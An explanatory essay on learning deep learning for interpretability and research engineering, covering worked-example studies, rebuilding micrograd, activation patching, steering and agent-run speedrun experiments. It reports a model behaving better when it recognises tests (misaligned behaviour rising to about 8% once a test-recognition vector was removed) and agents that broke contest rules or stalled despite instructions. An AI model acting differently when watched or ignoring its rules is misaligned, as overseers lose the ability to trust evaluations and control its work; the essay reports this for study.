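Some of the best-known experiments in education favour studying solutions over finding them. Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, gave some students problems to solve and others worked solutions to study, each paired with a similar problem to solve. The second group finished the practice sooner. They then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

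The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. Beginners who are searching for a step that might work have little attention left for noticing why the correct steps work. Programming makes this worse because the search covers several subjects. A beginner could spend an evening on a mistake like the misplaced brackets in Karpathy's micrograd lecture without learning anything about gradients.

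The advantage of worked examples shrinks and can reverse as people gain experience. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues taught trade apprentices to program controllers for relay circuits. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but more from solving problems after further training, probably because studying steps they already understood had become a distraction.

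Completing a partly written program is also a useful middle course between reading a program and writing one. Van Merriënboer (1990), in *Strategies for Programming Instruction in High School*, compared students who completed and changed partly written programs with students who wrote whole programs. Those who had completed programs were later better at constructing new ones. Nanda and Smith's GPT-2 template and ARENA's exercises also give students partly written code to complete.

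These results do not really contradict the Harvard experiment. Its students had already spent most of a semester on mechanics, had help during the attempt, and saw a full solution soon afterwards. A newcomer trying to build a network alone has none of these advantages. A Karpathy lecture, which is a very long worked example, is a good place for them to start, provided they stop regularly to solve something themselves.

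People can also be experienced in one part of the material and new to another. A software engineer who has forgotten calculus should watch Karpathy derive a slope before trying one, but could write the `Value` class before seeing his version. A mathematician who is new to programming could try the derivation first, but should watch him write the class.

### Typing along or rebuilding

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts learning activities into four levels and predicts that people learn more at each higher level. At the passive level, learners only receive information. At the active level, they handle the material without adding to it, for example by copying out a solution. At the constructive level, they produce something the material didn't contain, such as their own explanation. At the interactive level, two people do this together and respond to each other's ideas. The table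 applies the scale to the causal mask in Karpathy's GPT lecture.

| Activity | What the learner does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Listens while Karpathy writes the mask | Passive |
| Typing along | Copies the line and runs it | Active |
| Rebuilding from memory | Writes a working mask in an empty notebook | Active if they have memorised the line, constructive if they have to work it out |
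| Extending the program | Changes the mask so that each character sees only the previous four | Constructive |

On this scale, typing along is only one level above watching, even though it produces a complete program. A learner can reach the constructive level without writing code, for example by pausing a 3Blue1Brown video and explaining why masked attention scores have to be set to minus infinity. Pairs in ARENA reach the interactive level when both partners contribute, but not when one types and the other watches in silence.

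Typing out the code still has some value for people who are new to Python, because they make small mistakes and learn to read error messages. For an experienced programmer it probably adds little, and the time would be better spent on rebuilding the network.

Memory research supports rebuilding, preferably on a later day. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. The students who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). The passages were ordinary prose rather than code, but the result will be familiar to people who have followed a tutorial easily and then been unable to repeat it.

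### How far these results apply to deep learning

None of these studies compares a code-along course with visual explainers for deep learning. Neither did Cho and colleagues, whose participants wrote no code.

The methods are hard to compare partly because they can take different amounts of time. Both Harvard classes were the same length, but Song needed about ten hours to work through two hours of Karpathy's video. A fair trial would therefore give both groups ten hours. One group could build a small GPT while the other used explainers and answered questions that required predictions. A week later, everyone would explain what an attention head does, find a planted bug, and write a missing function.

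The coders would very probably do better on the bug and the function, because people tend to improve most at what they practise. The psychology students' exercises likewise helped most on the quizzes that resembled them. The result on the explanation is much harder to predict, and ten hours with good explainers and good questions might work just as well. This is enough to recommend building to future research engineers and interpretability researchers, who will have to write and check code anyway. It does not support Karpathy's stronger view that building is the only way to understand something deeply.

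### Working through one lecture

At Song's rate, the micrograd lecture takes about 12 hours of work. A reasonable plan is to spend about four hours on the first viewing, three on rebuilding the engine, and five on testing, breaking and extending it. This split is based on the evidence above, not on a trial of the plan.

During the first viewing, the learner pauses whenever Karpathy is about to run a cell and writes down the result they expect, with a number if possible. Beginners can alternate examples and problems, as Sweller and Cooper's students did. For example, they can watch him find the slopes for $(ab+c)f$, then pause before the neuron and find its slopes themselves. Five minutes is long enough for most attempts. If the answer is wrong, the learner writes a sentence explaining why before continuing, because the mistake is otherwise easy to forget.

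The next day, the learner opens an empty notebook and writes the `Value` class without the video. After ten minutes stuck on one point, they look up only that point, close the page, and mark the line for review. For the longer GPT program, Karpathy's rule is more realistic: the learner can consult the finished code but has to type everything. Someone who finds even that too difficult can delete the bodies of a few functions from a working copy and fill them in.

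The rebuilt engine then needs a test. PyTorch can run the same formula, so a short function is enough to compare the slopes:

```python
import torch

def compare(formula, numbers):
    mine = [Value(n) for n in numbers]
    theirs = [torch.tensor(n, dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
              for n in numbers]
    formula(*mine).backward()
    formula(*theirs).backward()
    for m, t in zip(mine, theirs):
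        print(round(m.grad, 3), round(t.grad.item(), 3))

compare(lambda a, b, c: ((a * b + c) * a).tanh(), [0.5, -1.0, 2.0])
```

Both columns should contain 0.597, 0.149 and 0.298. The formula uses $a$ twice on purpose, to catch an engine that overwrites slopes.

Once the test passes, the learner breaks the engine one change at a time and predicts the new numbers before each run. Replacing every `+=` with `=` changes only the slope for $a$, from 0.597 to −0.298, so training would move $a$ in the wrong direction. Removing `reversed` from the backward pass leaves all three slopes at zero, because each operation then runs before any slope has reached it.

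Removing the check for Values that the program has already visited is more instructive, because the test still passes. The test's formula reuses an input, which has nothing to send back, so visiting it twice doesn't change the result. The learner has to find a formula that exposes the bug, and so learns something about testing as well as backpropagation. One answer is to store $d=ab$ and return $d\times d$. The broken engine then sends the slope of $d$ back twice, so the slopes for $a$ and $b$ are double their correct values.

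The last stage is to add something new. The short `Value` class has no exponential, logarithm or division, so it can't compute the cross-entropy loss of a language model. The learner works out the three backward rules, where $g$ is again the incoming slope and $z$ is the output:

| Operation | What the input receives |
|---|---|
| $z=e^x$ | $z\,g$ |
| $z=\ln x$ | $g/x$ |
| $z=1/x$ | $-z^2g$ |

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three letters into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second letter is correct, the loss is 1.41 and the slopes should be 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. The learner can predict these slopes from the probabilities, then confirm them with PyTorch. Python's built-in `sum` will probably fail during this exercise because it starts from the plain number 0, which causes the same problem as `2 * a`.

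The learner then does Karpathy's own exercises and follows his other piece of advice, which is to explain the lecture to somebody. A friend who keeps asking why the slopes have to add up is more useful than one who just nods. About a week later, the learner writes the backward pass again from memory, which takes perhaps 15 minutes. If they have to look up most of it, they should rebuild the whole engine before starting the next lecture.

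## What carries over to interpretability research

Interpretability researchers use a transformer's forward pass every day and its training loop much less often. Nanda expects newcomers to be able to code four techniques on a model such as GPT-2 small: activation patching, linear probing, using sparse autoencoders, and finding the text that most strongly activates a unit. He counts steering vectors and direct logit attribution as useful extras. Someone who has written a small GPT already knows most of the arithmetic behind all six, but not how to design the experiments.

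### Six techniques

Activation patching tests where a model holds a piece of information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards the first answer. In Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the first (clean) prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The second (corrupted) prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", so the answer becomes "John". The output is measured as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Patching the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time shows that the information that decides the answer starts at the second subject, the name before "gave", and moves to the last word around layers 7 and 8. The learner already knows the residual stream and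 the scores from building a GPT, but has not yet used matched prompts or swapped activations between runs.

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each number in an activation vector. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, it has 768 weights and a bias, and it might learn to tell true statements from false ones. It works like the output layer of the letter models, but with one score instead of 27. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is again the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 or 0. The new part is choosing the examples, because if the true statements happen to be longer, the probe may learn to detect length. The probe may also find information that the model never uses.

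A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers hope that each direction has a recognisable meaning. Its layout is roughly that of a transformer's feed-forward network, which expands its input and then shrinks it back. The training goal is new, because the autoencoder must reproduce its own input while keeping most of its units at zero. Nanda asks newcomers only to write code that uses a trained autoencoder.

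To find out what such a unit or an ordinary neuron responds to, the researcher runs a large sample of text through the model, records the unit's activation at every token, and reads the passages with the highest values. The code is a forward pass and a sort. This can reveal neurons that would be hard to predict, such as those in GPT-2 small that respond to tokens in the footer of Etsy's terms and conditions. The learner has to get used to doubting the obvious interpretation, since a unit may behave quite differently on text outside the top passages.

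A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of prompt. In Nanda's exercise, the learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 small, and takes the difference between the two average activations at a middle layer. The learner then adds this vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 small writes, and has another model rate how happy the text is. Every layer already adds a vector to the stream, so steering just adds one more. The learner also has to choose the vector's size and check that the text still makes sense.

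Direct logit attribution splits a token's score into contributions from different parts of the model. The final residual stream $x$ is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers added, and the score for token $t$ is the dot product of $x$ with that token's output vector $u_t$:

$$l_t=u_t\cdot x=\sum_c u_t\cdot x_c$$

Here $x_c$ is the output of component $c$, such as one attention head. If a head's output has a dot product of 1.5 with $u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}}$, the head accounts for 1.5 of the gap between the two names' logits. For someone who has written the output layer, the only complication is the final normalisation, whose scale has to stay fixed for the components' contributions to add up.

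### Reading and editing activations

Code in the style of nanoGPT takes in tokens and returns scores, which is all that training requires. To see or change anything in between, researchers use hooks, functions that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its calculation. This code patches one position after the seventh block of a learner's GPT-2, assuming that the model returns only its scores:

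```python
saved = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    saved["x"] = output.detach()

def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, position] = saved["x"][:, position]
    return output                  # replaces the block's output

handle = model.blocks[6].register_forward_hook(save)
model(clean)
handle.remove()

handle = model.blocks[6].register_forward_hook(patch)
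scores = model(corrupted)
handle.remove()
```

A learner who forgets the last line leaves the hook in place, so every later run in the notebook is also patched, and PyTorch reports no error. The prompts also need the same number of tokens. If one name takes two tokens and the other takes one, every token after the name is at a different position in the two prompts. This is a practical reason to know how a tokenizer works.

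The learner can work out some results in advance, as with the starting loss of $\ln 27$. Copying an activation from the corrupted run back into the same run should change nothing. Copying in the clean stream at every position should reproduce the clean scores exactly, because the later blocks have no other input.

TransformerLens, a library Nanda created, provides hooks throughout a model, so a researcher can retrieve an activation by name. ARENA still taught it in June 2026. Its new exercises on attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal units influence one another on a single prompt, also use a newer library, circuit-tracer. Either library saves a lot of time, but a learner who has written a few hooks by hand will find it easier to tell when a library has patched the wrong thing.

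### Regrouping a head's four matrices

In the learner's program, each attention head has a query, a key and a value matrix, plus its share of the output matrix that mixes the heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) multiplies these four matrices in pairs. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers and each head has size 64, so $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are 64 by 768, and the head's part of the output matrix, $W_O$, is 768 by 64.

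If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position (after normalisation) and $x_j$ is the stream at an earlier one, the query is $W_Qx_i$ and the key is $W_Kx_j$. Their dot product is

$$(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,x_j$$

The query and key matrices therefore affect the result only through their product, $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which decides where the head looks. The value and output matrices also act one after the other. If the head gives position $j$ a weight of $w_{ij}$, position $j$ contributes

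$$w_{ij}\,W_O(W_Vx_j)=w_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The product $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ decides what the head moves. (GPT-2 also has biases, which these formulas leave out.)

A made-up head of size 1 shows the two products at work on the phrase "blue creature". The stream has three numbers, for "is a noun", "is an adjective" and "is blue", so "blue" is $(0,1,1)$ and "creature" is $(1,0,0)$. The query matrix picks out the first number, the key matrix the second, and the value matrix the third, and the output matrix writes the value back into the third place:

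$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When the head is at "creature", the score for "blue" is 1 and the score for "creature" itself is 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The head moves 0.73 of the blueness, and the vector for "creature" becomes $(1,0,0.73)$. Changing $W_{OV}$ would change what the head moves, but it would still attend to the adjective.

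Both products in GPT-2 small are 768 by 768, but neither can have a rank above 64 because everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers. At least 704 of the 768 independent directions in the stream therefore make no difference to what a head moves, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream and hardly affect each other. The low rank is also why programs store two smaller matrices instead of their product. The two matrices hold 98,304 numbers between them, while the product has 589,824.

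Elhage and colleagues applied the regrouping to models with at most two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. A model with no layers is the same as the letter-pair model from the start of Karpathy's GPT build, with tokens in place of letters.

In a one-layer model, an attention head can make a strange kind of mistake because $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ act separately. Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". $W_{QK}$ makes the head attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at". $W_{OV}$ then raises the scores for both "mind" and "bay" in either case, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in real heads. They are much easier to explain from the two products than from the model's output alone.

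In a two-layer model, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position. The second head then attends to an earlier position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. If "Ralph Smith" appeared earlier in a text, the model can predict "Smith" the next time it reaches "Ralph". Researchers call the second head an induction head, and finding one is a standard exercise at ARENA.

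Elhage and colleagues had much less success applying the method to feed-forward networks, which hold two-thirds of the parameters in each of GPT-2's blocks, and called this a major weakness of their work. The method is also limited in many newer models, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so one fixed $W_{QK}$ no longer describes which positions a head attends to.

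Their analysis also contained a silent bug. To measure how strongly heads work together, their library calculated the size of a product of matrices, which it rearranged to save time. Rearranging preserves some quantities, such as the sum of the diagonal, which is the same for $AB$ and $BA$, but it can change the size of the matrix, since $AB$ can be all zeros when $BA$ is not. The code ran and produced a plausible diagram that showed less cooperation between heads than there was. A small test with random matrices would have caught the bug, much as a gradient check catches a wrong slope.

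### Estimating a swap from its gradient

Activation patching takes one forward pass for every activation the researcher wants to test. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Backpropagation already solves this problem for parameters, since a single backward pass replaces microgpt's 4,193 runs. *Attribution Patching* applies the same idea to activations. If $M$ is the measure, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the estimated effect of a swap is

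$$(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The total cost is about that of four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times less than testing each head separately.

Micrograd learners have already seen gradients of this kind. In the lecture's example, $L=(ab+c)f$, the intermediate result $e=ab$ is −6, and the slope of $L$ with respect to $e$ is −2. Changing $e$ to −5 should therefore change $L$ by $1\times(-2)=-2$, and it does, from −8 to −10. PyTorch also calculates the slopes for intermediate results but doesn't keep them unless the learner asks it to, for example with `retain_grad()`.

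The estimate is exact in that example because $L$ is linear in $e$. For tanh, which is curved, the estimate can be badly wrong. The slope of tanh at 0.5 is 0.79, so the estimated change in output when the input moves from 0.5 to 1.5 is a rise of 0.79. The actual rise is 0.44, because the curve flattens along the way. The table also shows a move in the opposite direction, a move out of a saturated region, and two ways to improve the estimate.

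| Input moves from | True change | Slope only | Slope and curvature | Average of two slopes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 to 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| 4 to 0 | −1.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.86 |

The last row is the most worrying for a researcher. Researchers usually use attribution patching to estimate every effect, then test the largest ones with real swaps. An overestimate wastes a little time, but a component with an estimate near zero is never tested with a swap. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. One remedy is to average gradients over several points between the two inputs, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains for estimates of the connections between components.

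*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the rest of the network after the swapped activation, not from the curve of the neuron itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the single neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curve gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. In the table, tanh should therefore stand for everything between the swapped activation and the final score.

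Zhang and Wang's correction uses the curvature of that whole path and takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. For the first row of the table, this score is $0.36/0.79\approx0.46$, which suggests that the estimate could be off by almost half. For large changes, they split the move into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter model.

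In Nanda's own test on the John and Mary prompts, the estimates were good for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, but poor for the first feed-forward layer and for the whole residual stream, where a swap is a large change.

### A GPT-2 written for taking apart

A learner who wants to do interpretability can write GPT-2 with Karpathy or fill in Nanda's template, and either way they end up with a working model. Nanda and Smith think the biggest difference between interpretability and the rest of machine learning is probably that interpretability requires a deep understanding of the model's parts. In ordinary machine learning, people can often treat the model as a black box.

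The template's tests let learners check their code as they write it. In *GPT-2 From Scratch*, a learner who followed Nanda's tutorial confirmed that the activations of each part, from normalisation to the full transformer block, matched those of a reference GPT-2. Testing each part shows where a mistake is, while Karpathy's check with OpenAI's weights shows only whether the finished model has a serious one.

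The other difference is how the code stores the heads. nanoGPT handles them all at once, while code for interpretability usually keeps separate matrices for each head. Nanda and Smith strongly recommend einsum, a PyTorch function in which the programmer gives each dimension a letter, for multiplying such arrays:

```python
each_head = torch.einsum("phd,hdw->phw", z, W_O)
all_heads = torch.einsum("phd,hdw->pw", z, W_O)
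```

Here `z` holds the heads' results before the output matrix, and the letters stand for position, head, head size and width. Einsum sums over any letter missing after the arrow. The first line keeps each head's contribution separate, which direct logit attribution needs. The second gives their sum, which is what an ordinary transformer adds to the residual stream, apart from a bias.

Karpathy's lecture is easier to start with because it adds one part at a time and shows what each is for. For interpretability, the template is better as a second project. Neither teaches how to find out what an unfamiliar attention head does.

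### Testing an explanation

The John and Mary result has at least two possible explanations. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that fact to the last word. Or it might send the name itself and check for repeats at the end. Both would look the same in the patching experiment, which shows where the deciding information is but not what the model does with it. A researcher has to design other pairs of prompts to distinguish between such explanations, for example by swapping the first two names or using a third name for the giver.

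The measure can also be misleading. GPT-2 small favors "John" over "Mary" by about 1 whatever the sentence, which is a third of the total gap of 3. Repeating the experiment with the names exchanged and averaging the results cancels this bias. Another problem is that if the gap is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a swap that only destroys all information about the names brings the gap to 0, which counts as a 50% recovery even though the swap restored nothing.

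The direction of the swap matters too. Suppose two heads carry the same kind of information.

| Swap of one head | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into the corrupted run | Restores the answer | Has no effect |
| Corrupted activation into the clean run | Has no effect | Breaks the answer |

In GPT-2 small, some attention heads take over when another stops working. Nanda suspects that dropout during training encouraged this, since a model that randomly loses connections benefits from backups. A beginner who switches off a head and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the head does nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives advice on such experiments, including which measure to use and how much a result shows about the model's mechanism.

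Building a GPT provides little practice at this, because the learner can always get the right answer from the instructor's code or a test. Nanda's short throwaway projects are better practice. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes, changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and remembering that feeling convinced of an explanation doesn't make it true.

### What the field now needs

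Nanda's team has moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer models, as Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025. The team now starts from a safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders but has since given them lower priority. The team had expected probes built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

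Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A newcomer who has built a small GPT could write the subtraction in a few lines, but it is much harder to show that the vector removed the model's recognition of tests rather than damaging its behaviour in some other way.

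Some researchers disagree with the change of direction. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. A person who joins that work will use the regrouped matrices and attribution patching far more than someone who trains probes. Nanda's list of techniques and Google DeepMind's new strategy come largely from the same people, so a beginner should also check what kind of work their prospective mentor does.

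Reasoning models also reduce the need to build a network from scratch. Their answers can take thousands of tokens to produce, and a patching experiment on a single next token covers very little of that process. Researchers can instead delete one sentence from a model's reasoning, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often the final answer changes. This requires only the sampling loop from the first makemore lecture and access to the model's text.

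ARENA's 2026 material reflects these changes. It has new exercises on linear probes, attribution graphs, reasoning models, and models that other researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. In one exercise, learners try to find out why a steering experiment failed. ARENA still recommends its transformer day as preparation for all the new exercises. In the attribution graph exercises, learners first write the hooks and backward passes themselves, so they use gradients of activations again.

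ARENA reports that participants' confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10 over the 2026 programme, and that nine of the 26 chose interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum. One participant asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on the subject as industry priorities change. Reducing the detailed circuit work would be reasonable, but probes and steering also depend on knowing what the residual stream is and which position an activation belongs to.

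For most newcomers, one gradient engine and one transformer are therefore worth writing, while batch normalisation by hand and a full GPT-2 training run can wait. Song's shortened route through four of Karpathy's lectures takes just under 40 hours at Song's rate. Adding Nanda's template still leaves most of his 200 hours for the six techniques. Somebody who mainly wants to study the written reasoning of large models could skip the template.

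A visual explainer is enough to follow many interpretability results. After the 3Blue1Brown attention video, a reader can understand that one part of an attention head determines which words it attends to and another determines what information it moves, and why adding a direction to the residual stream might make a model's text more cheerful. With Transformer Explainer, they can type in the John and Mary sentence and see which words each head attends to. But the tool has no control for replacing a head's output, so a learner who thinks a head copies the name "Mary" can't use it to test that idea.

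## What carries over to research engineering when AI writes much of the code

Research engineers use more of "Zero to Hero" than interpretability researchers do, because they train models as well as examine them. The lectures on tensor shapes, learning rates and silent bugs are directly useful to them. But Karpathy's course doesn't cover a lot of the engineering done at safety organisations, and AI assistants now write much of the code.

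### What the lectures leave out

Safety research involves several kinds of work that the lectures hardly cover. One is building AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

| Work | "Zero to Hero" | ARENA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loops and tensor shapes | Most lectures | Fundamentals and transformers |
| Debugging a network that trains badly | Lecture 4 especially | During the exercises |
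| Reinforcement learning on language models | No | Reinforcement learning week |
| Evaluations and agents | Hardly | Evaluations week |
| Training on several GPUs | GPT-2 lecture | Not a listed topic |
| Changing a large code base | No | Not a listed topic |

ARENA participants rated their ability to build an agent at 4.5 out of 10 before the programme and 8.3 after it. Their ratings for applying RLHF rose from 4.6 to 8.5. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning and 1.3 weeks for evaluations. At 40 hours a week, that is 184 hours, twice as long as all of "Zero to Hero" seems to take. Someone who has finished every lecture may still have to do most of the preparation for a research engineering job.

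The short estimate for evaluations makes them look easy, but some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 12 of 100 test prompts and a new version does so on 8 of another 100. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of prompts for each, the standard error of the difference is

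$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which is 4.2 percentage points here. The improvement of 4 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts each and the same rates, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the improvement would probably be real. Nothing in the lectures prepares a learner for this, apart from the noisy batch losses in the makemore notebooks.

Learners can use Karpathy's code to start filling some of the other gaps. The GPT-2 lecture includes a run on eight GPUs, and companies value experience with multi-GPU runs. nanochat is a manageable first code base for practicing changes to code someone else wrote.

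Entry tests focus on Python, which is a prerequisite for the lectures. For its summer 2026 programme, ARENA ran its coding test between 19 March and 5 April and interviewed applicants the following week.

AI assistants have made remote tests harder to trust. In one pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people paid to do online coding tasks without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% of the next group still did. An employer who wants to measure unaided skill therefore has a good reason to add a live interview or a supervised test, and applicants would benefit from practising writing Python for an hour at a time without help.

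### The nanoGPT speedrun

People also use small GPT programs for research. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that started from Karpathy's GPT-2 code. Entrants use eight H100 GPUs and compete to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. Each record comes with its code and a description of the change. At $24 an hour, an 80-second run costs about 53 cents, plus the cost of setting up the machine.

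| Date | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | The 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | A class project by three Yale students |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Many changes at once, including low-precision arithmetic |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | A lookup table of text |

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records. These came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and new inventions by 1.6, which multiply to roughly the total. Fairly routine changes accounted for most of the gain. One contributor got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch tool for attention.

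The most influential invention was Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update is about equally large in every direction. Developers have since used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest's list of records includes only successes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the dozens of failed experiments the Yale students went through to save 0.6 seconds, and this is probably a fairer picture of a research engineer's week.

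The latest time comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), whose method is distantly related to the letter-pair table in Karpathy's second lecture. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which tokens follow each sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of text. The program gives the model the most common continuations as hints, and the model learns how much weight to give them.

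The effect is largest on text that repeats only occasionally. The validation set contains passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, which corresponds to a probability of 83% to 97%. Brunborg says most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

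This made the run six times as fast as the previous record and 400 times as fast as the original. But a model that can look up the continuation needs to learn less before it reaches 3.28, so the new time is a poor guide to how quickly a GPT can learn without a table. An engineer who compared only the times would miss this.

### Agents that run the experiments

Since every record has a before and an after, the contest also makes a good test for AI agents. In Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, there are 19 tasks, each of which gives an agent the code for one record and asks it to match the next. The agent may also get hints, from pseudocode to a short paper explaining the improvement. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

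$$\frac{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record is 200 seconds and the new one is 180, an agent that reaches 195 seconds scores 25%. Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

Agents soon did better, and between late 2025 and early 2026, four entries in the contest's official history credited an AI agent together with a person. METR considered none of the four ideas deep, but they looked much like recent human ones. One agent found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive, which uses AI for AI research, had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, but Brunborg's list of records does not include that time.

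Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) has the most detail on how agents behave. The company used a different version of the contest, in which the model and data are fixed. Agents try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing the optimiser, its settings and the starting weights. Over about two weeks, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs. These took about 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $42,000 at $3 an hour. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990.

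The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude also stopped for hours to ask what to do next, despite instructions to continue.

Such results go out of date quickly. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, the baseline is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 811 experiments in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap, up from 41% after its first day. GPT-5.5, one of the two models from the May experiment, closed 8% in a run of about a day.

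Karpathy's autoresearch project, from early 2026, reduces this kind of work to a short loop. An agent changes the training code of a small language model, runs it, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it otherwise. By default each run lasts five minutes, so an agent can do nearly 100 in a night. METR mentions that the method has made nanochat faster. Engineers on Amazon's book recommendation team put the 630-line script into production. Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) describes what happened over twelve weeks.

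This evidence doesn't settle how much research AI agents can do alone. Owen (2026) answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence. Maier (2026) describes a much larger trial in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories published studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, nearly a third of the agents openly corrected one of their own claims before publishing the study.

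### Whether to write a GPT by hand

An agent can write a small GPT in minutes, so learners no longer need to write one themselves to have a working copy. The roughly 90 hours that "Zero to Hero" takes would cover two to eleven of Nanda's throwaway research projects, which last one to five days each. Those projects give practice in choosing a question and deciding what a result means, and an AI assistant can supply PyTorch details as they come up. Nanda considers language models a key tool for learning the field and thinks newcomers who don't use them regularly are missing out.

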